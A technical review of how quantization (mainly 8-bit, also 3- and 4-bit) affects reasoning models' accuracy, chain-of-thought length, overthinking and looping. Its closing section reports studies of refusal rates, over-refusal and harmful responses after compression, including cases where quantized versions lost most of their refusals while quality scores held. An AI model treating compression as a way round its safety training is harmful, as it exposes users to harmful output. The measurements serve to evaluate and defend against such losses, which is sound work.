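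| Benchmark | Model | 16-bit cache | FP8 cache | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3-32B | 43.61% | 42.11% | 58 → 56 of 133 |
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3-32B, 4-bit weights | 40.60% | 39.10% | 54 → 52 of 133 |
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 51.56% | 46.88% | 33 → 30 of 64 |
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.81% | 28.13% | 21 → 18 of 64 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | Qwen3-32B | 50.00% | 35.71% | 7 → 5 of 14 |

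The 14.3-point drop on LiveCodeBench may therefore be a loss of two problems out of 14. Larger multiples, such as four out of 28, would also fit, but if the samples were this small, two or three lost answers are too few to make the drop in any single row significant.

The five rows together are more suggestive, with a net loss of 12 answers out of 408. If 10% of answers flipped at random, a loss that large would happen about 4% of the time, and if 20% flipped, about 11%. These figures treat the rows as independent, although some share questions.

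The LiveCodeBench result is also hard to explain as a rounding effect. Programming problems have short prompts, and only the prompt's cache was in FP8. If Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, most of the cache it read was in 16 bits.

### Outliers in the keys

Liu and colleagues tested much coarser caches on reasoning models, keeping weights and activations in 16 bits. The table shows the change in average accuracy with a 4-bit cache. QuaRot gives each token its own scales after the rotation. KVQuant*, a simplified version of an earlier method, gives each key channel a fixed scale.

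| Model | QuaRot, 4-bit cache | KVQuant*, 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −46.19 | −1.30 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −57.04 | −1.71 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +0.41 | −2.34 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −0.96 | −0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −0.64 | −2.79 |
| QwQ-32B | −0.14 | +1.57 |

Models of 14B and above lost less than 1 point with a 4-bit QuaRot cache, but the 70B model lost 2.79 with KVQuant*. The two small Qwen models collapsed under QuaRot. Liu and colleagues trace this to the bias, a constant vector that these models add to every key. In the 1.5B model, its largest entry is 402. Rotation spreads such an outlier over 128 entries, each about 36 or -36. The 16 values of a 4-bit format are then almost 5 apart, which is too coarse to represent the rest of the key accurately. KVQuant* avoided the collapse only because Liu and colleagues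 rounded the keys before adding the bias. When they rounded afterwards, the 7B model lost 55.77 points.

With 8-bit integers, the values after rotation would be only 0.28 apart. That fits the 1.5B model scoring slightly higher with QuaRot at W8A8KV8 than in BF16. Plain FP8 is riskier here because E4M3 values near 402 are 32 apart, so rounding can move that entry by up to 16. If the matching query entry is 1, the score changes by up to 16/√128, or 1.4, which can multiply a token's weight by four.

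*Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that, with vLLM's default FP8 cache, a Qwen2.5 model scored 1.6% on MATH-500, a distilled Llama model scored 67.0% and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 76.0%. Reasoning models from the Qwen2 family collapsed unless the first layer was protected. These are single runs, but chance cannot explain a score near zero. The paper tested only perplexity and accuracy, but it cites earlier work in which cache quantization removed refusals with almost no change in perplexity.

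A similar failure may explain why *What Broke & Why* calls an FP8 cache "poison" for reinforcement learning. It argues that the error compounds with length because the model rereads the rounded cache at every step. It measured a KL divergence from the original model of 7.61 per token, against a limit of 0.05. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding* reports 0.0037 for Llama-3.1-8B with an FP8 cache, about 2,000 times lower. A gap that large suggests that the higher figure came from extreme outliers in the model or a software fault, rather than from ordinary rounding.

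Qwen3 models no longer have key biases. The biases therefore cannot explain SplitZip's results, all of which come from Qwen3 and later models.

### Tests on long reasoning

Short tests could still miss errors that build up. A test that calculates the whole cache in 16 bits and then rounds it could also miss them, because it leaves out the errors that a rounded cache passes on to later layers and tokens (*KVarN*, 2026).

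Some evidence suggests that the harm grows with text length. *CarrierKV* (2026) measured perplexity on books with the keys stored in FP8. For Qwen3-4B, perplexity was 0.10 higher than with a 16-bit cache over the first 4,000 tokens of a 32,000-token text, and 0.27 higher over the last 4,000. For Qwen3-8B, it was only 0.12 higher over the last 4,000 tokens. Perplexity on a fixed text does not show how many final answers would change.

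Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers after reasoning chains that often ran to tens of thousands of tokens. They used FP8 for both the cache and attention, with all scales set to 1.0. Each model answered AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench ten times, and GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 five times. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost at most 1 to 2 points. Its worst result was on GPQA-Diamond, where it kept 97% of its BF16 score. Qwen3.5-27B lost at most 0.7 points.

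These losses could be due to chance. If question difficulty is evenly spread, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points on GPQA-Diamond with five runs and 3.3 points on AIME with ten. The results rule out a collapse in accuracy for these two models, but not a loss of half a point.

*A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques, May 2026) compared FP8 caches with 3-bit and 4-bit caches on the same four benchmarks. With an FP8 cache, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking kept over 98% of its average accuracy, and MiniMax-M2.7, a model with more than 200 billion weights, kept over 99%. The Qwen model lost about 20 points with 3-bit keys, so these benchmarks can detect serious damage from cache quantization.

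The developers of vLLM have an interest in showing that its features work, but they also reported the Hopper flaw and a drop in Kimi-K2.5's scores with default scales. The drop, on tests of finding information in long texts, was modest but consistent. They recommend calibrating the scales in such cases.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the size of the tests. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.79 points using 25,282 questions. Liu and colleagues used about a tenth as many, so each of their averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The loss they found, below 1 point, is consistent with a true loss of 0.79 points. SplitZip's samples are too small to contradict either study.

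The choice of scales can explain the collapses, because only extreme keys cause problems at a scale of 1.0. It is less likely to explain the small Llama losses, because E4M3's relative precision is nearly constant over most of its range.

The attention kernel is a more plausible cause of those losses. Liu and colleagues kept the queries in 16 bits, whereas the Amazon study rounded them and ran on vLLM 0.10.0, which predates the fix for the Hopper flaw. But the flaw was severe only in very long texts, and most of the Amazon questions were short. The TurboQuant study also shows no sign of a large loss of accuracy from FP8 attention. One of its versions stored keys in 8 bits and values in 4 but calculated attention in BF16, and its accuracy on reasoning tasks was close to FP8's.

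The type of task probably matters too, since the 8B Llama lost more on written mathematics than on multiple-choice questions. Separating these causes would require running that model on the same 25,282 questions with an FP8 cache and 16-bit attention, which none of these studies did.

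## Length and errors of the chain of thought

A quantized model can keep its accuracy but need more tokens to reach each answer, which reduces the time saved by quantization. A model that generates tokens 1.3 times as fast but writes 30% more of them takes just as long to answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit weights made token generation 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in a speed test. But with 4-bit weights, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to work through questions from BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, compared with 285 seconds in BF16.

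Slightly longer reasoning can substantially slow a busy server. When Lian and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of Qwen3-30B by 10% with 64 requests in a batch, the slowest tenth of users waited at least 1,400 seconds for the first visible word, up from 1,050, and the server completed about 15% fewer requests per second.

### Measuring length

Lian and colleagues measure the increase with the CoT Token Inflation Ratio, where CoT stands for chain of thought:

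inflation = (L_q − L_16) / L_16

L_q and L_16 are the average numbers of reasoning tokens that the quantized and BF16 versions generate on the same questions. On BBH, Qwen3-4B averaged 2,674 tokens in BF16 and 5,470 after plain rounding of its weights to INT4. The relative change is (5,470 − 2,674) / 2,674, or +104.6%. Lian and colleagues calculate this change separately for six benchmarks and average the results.

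The formula compares average lengths, so the longest answers affect it most. Suppose one answer grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and another stays at 20,000. The inflation ratio is only 4.8%, but the average increase per question is 50%. The inflation ratio is better for estimating compute, but the average increase per question shows more clearly whether the model reasons differently on a typical question.

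A limit on output length can hide inflation and turn it into lost accuracy. If the software stops every answer at 32,768 tokens, an answer that would never have ended counts as 32,768 tokens and usually as wrong. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) calls the share of answers that exceed the limit the truncation rate, ρ. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − ρ) · α_c + ρ · α_t

where α_c is the accuracy of finished answers and α_t that of truncated ones. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, these were 99.0% and 31.8%. If quantization raised the truncation rate by 5 points and changed nothing else, accuracy would fall by 3.4 points. A higher limit would not recover the whole gap, because the questions that need the longest answers also tend to be the hardest.

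### Length at 8 bits

The most detailed 8-bit figures come from *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, by Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta. They ran five reasoning models on the same five benchmarks as Liu and colleagues, with random sampling. The table gives the average number of tokens in BF16 and how that number changed after quantization. The W8A8KV8 and W4A4KV4 versions use FlatQuant, and the 3-bit versions use AWQ, which rounds only the weights.

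| Model | BF16 | W8A8KV8 | W4A4KV4 | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11,248 | +249 | +3,785 | +16,801 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,988 | −73 | +4,970 | +2,027 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9,551 | −71 | +613 | +517 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 8,502 | −330 | −78 | +1,231 |
| QwQ-32B | 9,947 | – | – | +598 |

At 8 bits, three of the four models produced slightly shorter outputs than in BF16. Under Lian and colleagues' formula, average length inflation was +1.4% for the 1.5B model, −0.3% for the 7B model, −0.7% for the Llama model and −2.2% for the 14B model. Outputs were longer in eight of the 20 benchmark results and shorter in the other 12.

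Chance could explain all of these changes. On AIME questions, the length of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers varied by about 9,000 tokens between 16-bit runs. If answers vary that much on the three benchmarks with the longest chains, the standard error of each model's average change is about 350 tokens. The average change across the four models is −56 tokens, so a true average increase of more than about 300 tokens (3%) is unlikely.

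Liu and colleagues also found that their W8A8KV8 models produced outputs about as long as those of the BF16 originals on every benchmark and at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Outputs grew longer with 3-bit weights and with W4A4KV4, most of all in the 1.5B model. The abstract's claim that quantized models do not produce longer outputs therefore holds only for the milder settings.

Both studies measured the length of the chain of thought at 8 bits with FlatQuant and integer formats, and neither tested FP8. At 8 bits, SmoothQuant reduced the 1.5B model's accuracy much more than FlatQuant did, so it could also have affected the length of the model's chain of thought.

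### Longer chains at 3 and 4 bits

Lian and colleagues tested only lower precisions, rounding the weights of two Qwen3 models to 4 and 3 bits and leaving the activations and cache in 16 bits. They used 30 AIME problems and 100 questions from each of the other benchmarks. The table gives the average inflation ratio over six benchmarks. The HQQ method needs no calibration data, and ParoQuant rotates pairs of channels to even out their sizes.

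| Method | Qwen3-4B, INT4 | Qwen3-4B, INT3 | Qwen3-30B, INT4 | Qwen3-30B, INT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | +42.5% | – | +43.0% | – |
| AWQ | +8.2% | +276.1% | +14.4% | +32.8% |
| GPTQ | +12.0% | +48.7% | +3.7% | +19.0% |
| HQQ | +6.0% | +292.1% | +3.9% | +60.1% |
| ParoQuant | +4.7% | +24.5% | – | – |

At INT4, the average increase in answer length ranges from 3.7% to 43%. The 43% comes from plain rounding, which few engineers would use at 4 bits. With the other methods, the average increase is at most 14.4%. A single result of this size could be chance, since each version ran only once. But answers grew longer in 32 of the 42 comparisons without plain rounding, so INT4 probably lengthens them slightly.

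The 292% figure depends heavily on one benchmark. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, the INT3 version of Qwen3-4B quantized with HQQ averaged 54,018 tokens per answer, compared with 4,692 in BF16. Without MBPP, its average inflation falls to 140%. The whole increase on MBPP could have come from 19 of the 100 answers running to the model's maximum of about 262,000 tokens. Accuracy on the same questions fell from 92% to 66%.

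A limit on reasoning tokens can hide how much quantization lengthens the chain of thought. Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on BFCL, where a model calls software tools over several turns, and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per step. The model used 6,556 tokens per task in BF16, 7,425 with INT4 weights and 7,455 with INT3 weights, while the number of tool calls stayed between 7.4 and 7.9. Accuracy was 52% in BF16 and 51% at INT4, but only 31% at INT3. The limit probably cut off much of the extra text that the INT3 version would otherwise have written.

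To test whether longer chains simply come from questions that the model fails, Lian and colleagues split the questions by whether Qwen3-30B had answered them correctly in BF16. Inflation was higher on the questions that the BF16 model got right, and some quantized versions wrote less than it did on the others. They conclude that low-bit models use extra tokens on problems that the original can already solve.

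Part of this pattern could come from how the questions were split. A BF16 run that happens to go well is more likely to be short and correct, so a second run on the same question will tend to be longer. A run that happens to go badly is more likely to be long and wrong, so a second run will tend to be shorter. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both versions answer correctly, or would include a second BF16 run to show how much the length changes without quantization.

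Lian and colleagues also found more repetition in the INT3 versions on MBPP. They split each chain into steps and measured the share of steps that closely resembled at least one other step. This share rises with the length of the chain even if the model is no more repetitive. If any two steps have a 1% chance of being near-duplicates, a step in a 20-step chain has a 17% chance of counting as repeated, and a step in a 100-step chain has a 63% chance.

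Lotfi and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and quantization method, and the models that lost more accuracy tended to have larger increases in output length. The rank correlation between the two changes was −0.73. On MATH-500, 3-bit AWQ cut the 1.5B model's accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and raised its average output length from 5,156 to 23,444 tokens. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 14.5 points of accuracy under the same method while its output grew by only 5%.

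### Overthinking errors

Lotfi and colleagues suspected that the extra text itself caused failures. They sorted the wrong answers of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 into four types. In an overthinking error, the model reaches the right answer in its reasoning but does not give it as the final answer. In a logical error, it follows a wrong plan from early on. In an arithmetic error, it follows a sound plan but miscalculates. The fourth type covers bad formatting, invented conditions and all other errors.

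They labelled some of the answers by hand and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label the rest, giving it the problem, the correct answer and the model's full output. They adjusted GPT-5's instructions until its labels matched the human labels more than 95% of the time.

| Version | Errors on 500 questions | Overthinking errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 27% |
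| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 265 | 139 | 52% |

In one example, the task was to write the largest eight-digit binary number in base 10. The BF16 version answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ version also calculated 255, but its chain of thought then repeatedly raised doubts about the meaning of "eight-digit" and never reached a final answer.

Overthinking errors rose in all three quantized versions, but their share of all errors did not always rise. With 3-bit GPTQ, overthinking errors and total errors both roughly doubled. Only W4A4KV4 and 3-bit AWQ changed the mix of errors, and AWQ changed it more.

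The labelling rule may exaggerate that change. GPT-5 had to label a chain as overthinking whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, even if the chain also contained mistakes. A chain of 23,000 tokens contains many more candidate answers than one of 5,000, so the correct one is more likely to appear, perhaps as a guess that the model never had good reason to accept. The category also combines chains in which the model abandons a correct answer with chains in which it finds the answer and then gets stuck in a loop.

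*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between two failures in models with 2-bit weights. In a path-finding failure, the text becomes repetitive before the model has written any answer in the required form. In a commitment failure, the model writes such an answer but goes on checking and restating it. An overthinking error is similar to a commitment failure, except that the answer must be correct. Stopping the model earlier can rescue a correct answer only if the model has already found one.

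Lotfi and colleagues did not classify the W8A8KV8 version's errors by type. This version scored 84.8% on MATH-500, with 76 errors, only four more than in BF16. Overthinking could have replaced other errors, but 76 errors are too few for an increase as large as the one at 3 bits. The 8-bit version's responses on this benchmark were also slightly shorter than the BF16 version's.

### Rounding errors at uncertain steps

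To find out where 3-bit rounding changes the reasoning, Lotfi and colleagues gave the BF16 and 3-bit AWQ versions the same text and compared their predictions for each next token. They used the KL divergence:

KL = Σ_v p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the BF16 and 3-bit versions give to token v. The result is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. For each token that the 3-bit version had written at least 50 times, they averaged the KL divergence over all the positions where it appeared.

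The averages were highest for words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", and lowest for digits, brackets and other mathematical symbols. The 50 tokens with the highest averages also include "using", "if", "in" and "the", so not all of them express hesitation, but they tend to appear where a sentence could continue in several ways.

KL divergence also had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the entropy of the BF16 version's prediction, which measures how evenly the prediction spreads probability over different tokens. Nearly any small disturbance would produce a strong correlation like this. Suppose rounding lowers the odds of the more likely of two tokens by a third. Probabilities of 60% and 40% become 50% and 50%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.020. Probabilities of 99% and 1% become 98.5% and 1.5%, which gives 0.0009, about one twentieth as much.

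More generally, if rounding adds small independent errors of typical size σ to the scores, the average KL divergence is about

½ σ² · (1 − Σ_v p(v)²)

The part in brackets is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability and approaches 1 when many tokens share it. The correlation therefore does not depend on 3-bit rounding, and 8-bit rounding should also have most of its effect at uncertain steps.

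The effect should be far smaller at 8 bits, though. An 8-bit integer format divides a range into 255 steps and a 3-bit format divides the same range into 7, so 8-bit rounding errors would be about 36 times smaller and the KL divergence about 1,300 times smaller. The difference is smaller for W8A8KV8, which also rounds the activations and the cache. Lotfi and colleagues calculated KL divergence only for 3-bit AWQ, so the 8-bit figure is an estimate.

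KL divergence also does not show which tokens become more likely. Hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens at uncertain steps as at other steps, including in BF16. Random shifts in the probability of these words should mostly cancel out, as with accuracy. Rounding therefore lengthens the reasoning only if it consistently favours these words or causes more mistakes for the model to reconsider.

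The 3-bit version wrote 1.15 tokens from the high-divergence list for each token from the mathematical list, compared with 0.57 for the BF16 version. Loops that repeat phrases beginning with "Wait" could account for part of the increase. At 8 bits, the unchanged chain lengths suggest that the errors mostly cancel out. The 3-bit study can therefore help predict where 8-bit rounding will change the text, but it gives no reason to expect longer chains or more overthinking at 8 bits.

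### A penalty on hesitation words

Lotfi and colleagues then tested whether hesitation words control length. They drew up a list of about 50, including "wait", "but", "maybe" and "reconsider", and subtracted a fixed penalty λ from their scores at every step:

z′(v) = z(v) − λ, for every token v on the list

With λ = 1, the penalty lowers a word's chance of coming next from, for example, 20% to about 8%. It needs no training and almost no computation. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 4.0 on six quantized versions of the 1.5B model. At every strength, the chains became 12 to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

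Three other lists of 50 tokens were penalized for comparison. Penalizing random tokens made almost no difference. Penalizing the tokens with the highest KL divergence shortened the text but reduced accuracy at higher strengths. Penalizing those with the lowest KL divergence lengthened the text by up to 41% and cut accuracy by up to 9.5%.

Lotfi and colleagues take the result for the low-divergence tokens as evidence that these tokens do not cause the damage. But the low-divergence list also includes the markers that end the reasoning and the output, along with "Final", "Answer" and the command for boxing a final answer. Penalizing those tokens makes it harder for the model to stop, so longer text is expected. A better control would have excluded these stopping and answer tokens.

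Hesitation words influence length in both directions, and the stronger evidence comes from adding to their scores instead of subtracting. When Lotfi and colleagues made these words more likely in this way, the text grew by up to 445% and accuracy fell by up to 34%, while random tokens again had little effect.

In the worst case, 3-bit AWQ on MATH-500, the penalty also reduced overthinking errors from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194. Total errors fell by ten fewer than overthinking errors did, so some answers that no longer counted as overthinking were still wrong.

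However, the penalty also shortened reasoning in BF16. The table gives the average change in length at the penalty strength Lotfi and colleagues selected for each version.

| Model | BF16 | W8A8KV8 | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −9.2% | −11.8% | −28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −10.0% | −7.8% | −12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −5.6% | −4.7% | −12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −8.5% | −7.1% | −7.5% |
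| QwQ-32B | −9.6% | – | −9.6% |

Because the penalty also works without quantization, its success in a quantized model is not enough to show that quantization caused the extra hesitation. The models already hesitated before they were quantized. The difference from BF16 is stronger evidence, and it is large for the 1.5B model under 3-bit AWQ and absent for the 14B model and QwQ-32B. Lotfi and colleagues describe quantization as amplifying an existing failure.

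In the four models with 8-bit results, the penalty shortened the chain of thought by an average of 7.9% at W8A8KV8 and 8.3% in BF16. This suggests that 8-bit rounding did not add much needless hesitation, since the penalty should otherwise have removed more text from the 8-bit versions than from the originals.

The reported gains in accuracy are less reliable than the savings in length. Lotfi and colleagues chose the most accurate of the eight strengths using the same benchmarks on which they report results. For the 7B model in BF16, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the eight strengths was 1.9 points. With that much variation, the best of eight equally good settings would typically score about 2.7 points above their average, so selection could explain most of the gain.

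### Calibration and training

Lian and colleagues tried simple ways to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-4B after GPTQ. On MBPP, telling the INT4 version not to restate earlier steps saved 30% of its reasoning tokens but lowered accuracy from 90% to 81%. Telling it not to think saved 16% with no loss of accuracy at INT4, but the same instruction lowered accuracy by 5 points at INT3. A general repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token already used, also shortened the text but reduced accuracy. Mathematical reasoning has to reuse the same digits and symbols, so a penalty on all repetition also penalises tokens the model needs.

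The choice of calibration data made a much larger difference. With INT3 GPTQ, replacing Wikipedia text with the model's own mathematical reasoning raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut the average chain of thought from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens. This change doesn't require retraining the model. Some of the poor results at 3 bits may therefore come from unsuitable calibration text as much as from the number of bits.

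Quantization-aware training did slightly better than the best calibration data. Lian and colleagues used DiscQuant, which trains on the task itself to adjust how the weights are rounded. The INT3 model then reached 68% with 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 tokens in BF16. The gain over the best calibration data was three points, which is small for a test of 530 questions, but the outputs were also about a fifth shorter.

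A quantized model can still fail to finish its answers after training if it has only learned to continue reasoning that it did not write. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) examined a version of Qwen3-0.6B with 2.79 bits per weight that had been trained this way, through quantization-aware distillation. On 200 MATH-500 problems, 95% of its answers ran out of tokens, compared with 27% in BF16, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12%. The model had seen only well-formed reasoning during training, but in use it had to continue from its own mistakes. Training it on text that it had generated itself restored much of its ability to finish.

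At 8 bits, these remedies have little inflation to correct. They are more relevant to anyone who wants to go below 8 bits.

### Loops and unfinished answers at 8 bits

Reasoning models can loop even without quantization. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that every open reasoning model it tested looped at low sampling temperatures, where the software nearly always picks the most likely token. Looping was most common in small models, in distilled models and on hard problems, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a looping rate of 76%. Lian and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so loops may have contributed to their BF16 lengths as well as to the inflation. Lotfi and colleagues used random sampling, which reduces looping, but they based their error analysis on this 1.5B model.

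*Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* counted answers that ended in identical repeated phrases on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In slow-thinking mode, 34.2% of the 1B model's answers ended this way in FP16 and about 22% in INT8. The 7B model's rate stayed below 2.5% in both formats. The average length of the reasoning changed little in most settings.

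The 1B model went from 56 repetitive answers to about 36 in INT8. Chance alone would not usually produce so large a fall, though the researchers also compared other modes and models, which makes it more likely that one comparison would show such a fall by chance. They had calibrated the INT8 versions on data from the tested tasks, which may have helped reduce repetition. The result is good evidence that INT8 did not increase looping in these models, but weaker evidence that it reduces looping in general.

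The 1B model produced 20 fewer loops but only two more correct programs. Across all the models and modes in the study, 18% of repetitive answers were correct, compared with 87% of other answers. If repetition alone caused that gap, removing 20 loops should have produced about 14 more correct programs. Many of the loops probably occurred on problems that the model would have failed anyway.

For FP8, the evidence on unfinished answers is thinner, mainly the four or so extra empty responses from Gnani.AI's model.

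The clearest 8-bit failure occurs in models that replace much of the key-value cache with a fixed-size state. *STEPQuant* tested Qwen3.8-27B with this state in plain INT8 and everything else unchanged. The model's average over seven reasoning benchmarks fell from 80.60% to 71.86%. Accuracy on problems from the February 2026 HMMT competition fell from 74.2% to 58.7%, a drop too large to be chance with 64 attempts per problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only 0.6 points.

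The software rounds each key and value in an ordinary cache only once, but it rounds this state again after every token. The error in the state follows the rule

E_t = A_t · E_(t−1) + ε_t

where ε_t is the new rounding error and A_t describes how much of the old state the model keeps. If an entry keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, independent rounding errors build up to about 22 times the size of a single one. In a test with 6-bit values, the parts of the state with the longest memory also had the largest errors.

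Eight bits are still enough with a good quantization method. STEPQuant gives more precision to the long-lived parts of the state and uses separate scales for its rows and columns. With about 6 bits per number, it scored 80.59%, almost the same as the original.

Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving the state in 16 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a setup for serving Nvidia's larger model with the ordinary cache in FP8 and the fixed-size state in FP16. The software rounds each value in the state up or down at random, with the closer option more likely, so that the errors are not all in the same direction. Nvidia has also developed a method that keeps recent inputs in a small buffer and rounds the state only when the buffer is full, which adds fewer errors over a long answer.

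## Safety behaviour after compression

Developers train models to decline harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that quantization later rounds. Researchers use several measures to check whether a quantized model still behaves as trained. One is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Tests of over-refusal use requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

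Truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA check whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Bias tests such as BBQ check whether it relies on stereotypes, for example when a question does not give enough information to answer it. With a reasoning model, it also matters whether the chain of thought still shows how the model reached its answer, because people and software that monitor AI systems read it for signs of trouble.

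Two studies from 2024, *Decoding Compressed Trust* by Hong and colleagues and *Beyond Perplexity* by Zhichao Xu and colleagues, compared quantization with pruning, which deletes weights. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), the two studies found that quantization caused almost no loss of safety, while pruning caused a clear loss.

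### Quality scores as a guide to refusals

After compressing a model, engineers usually check first whether it still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a good result on that check makes a separate safety test unnecessary. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The formats were GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, at up to seven precision levels, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The 8-bit GGUF level, Q8_0, stores weights as 8-bit integers with one scale for every 32 weights.

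Kadadekar calls a compressed version a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. The last column of the table gives the largest change in refusals, in either direction, with a language model judging the responses.

| Format | Versions | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
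| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M (5-bit) | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

The hidden-danger rule uses a separate count of refusals, so a 3-bit version can meet it even though the judge's scores changed by only 8.18 points. The seven AWQ and GPTQ versions that met the rule lost between 12 and 68 points by that count.

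None of the four 8-bit versions met the rule. The published percentages are consistent with 220 harmful prompts per version, so a change of 2.6 points is about six prompts. If 5 to 10% of responses flip at random, the standard error is 1.5 to 2.1 points. A 2.6-point change could be due to chance, but a test of this size would often miss a real loss of 3 or 4 points. Four of the six models have an 8-bit result. Where a model had no 16-bit version, Kadadekar used the most precise version available as the baseline. For the other two models, that may have been the 8-bit version.

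The number of bits alone can't explain the 4-bit losses, because Q4_K_M, a GGUF format, also stores weights in roughly 4 bits and changed refusals by less than 3 points. The refusal rate of the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 points, but its BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points. Rounding would not normally improve a model that much. GGUF files usually run in different software from AWQ and GPTQ files, so a difference in how the software formatted the prompts may account for part of both changes.

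The choice of judge matters less. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them. All nine hidden dangers kept their classification, as did one version that narrowly missed the rule. However, both judges are language models, and the original judge's results differed by up to 65 points from those of a simple search for refusal phrases.

Kadadekar also paired each quality score with each safety score and calculated the correlation across each model's versions. All 36 pairs had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, six models would include both signs 97% of the time for any given pair. The mixed signs would therefore be expected if these quality scores do not consistently predict safety, and they do not show that the relationship really reverses between models.

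The evidence that compression can make a model less safe without a noticeable drop in quality therefore comes from 4 bits and below. At 8 bits, neither quality nor refusals changed much, so these results can't show whether a quality test would catch a loss of safety.

### Refusals with 8-bit weights

The most useful 8-bit figures come from *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), because it counts harmful responses as well as refusals. The paper tests five Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 2 9B in BF16 and in INT8 (using LLM.int8()) on 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. In the table, "harmful" is the share of responses to harmful requests that a separate grading model scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

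| Model | Harmful, BF16 | Harmful, INT8 | Refused, BF16 | Refused, INT8 | Over-refusal, BF16 | Over-refusal, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 0.3% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 38.3% | 35.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 3.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 7.3% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 34.5% | 37.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
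| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 90.4% | 89.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Across all six models, harmful responses fell from 498 to 497 out of 1,878, and over-refusals rose from 86 to 88 out of 1,920. If 5 to 10% of responses changed category, an overall increase in harmful responses of more than about 1 percentage point is unlikely. Smaller shifts within one model could still be real.

Qwen3-1.7B refused ten fewer requests in INT8 but also gave one fewer harmful response. A response that doesn't refuse may be vague or useless, so fewer refusals do not always mean more harm. For the model with extra safety training, the scoring overstates harm. This model usually warns the user and then suggests a safe alternative, which the phrase search does not count as a refusal and the grader often marks as harmful. In INT8, this model had nine more responses above the threshold, but its average harm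 score fell slightly.

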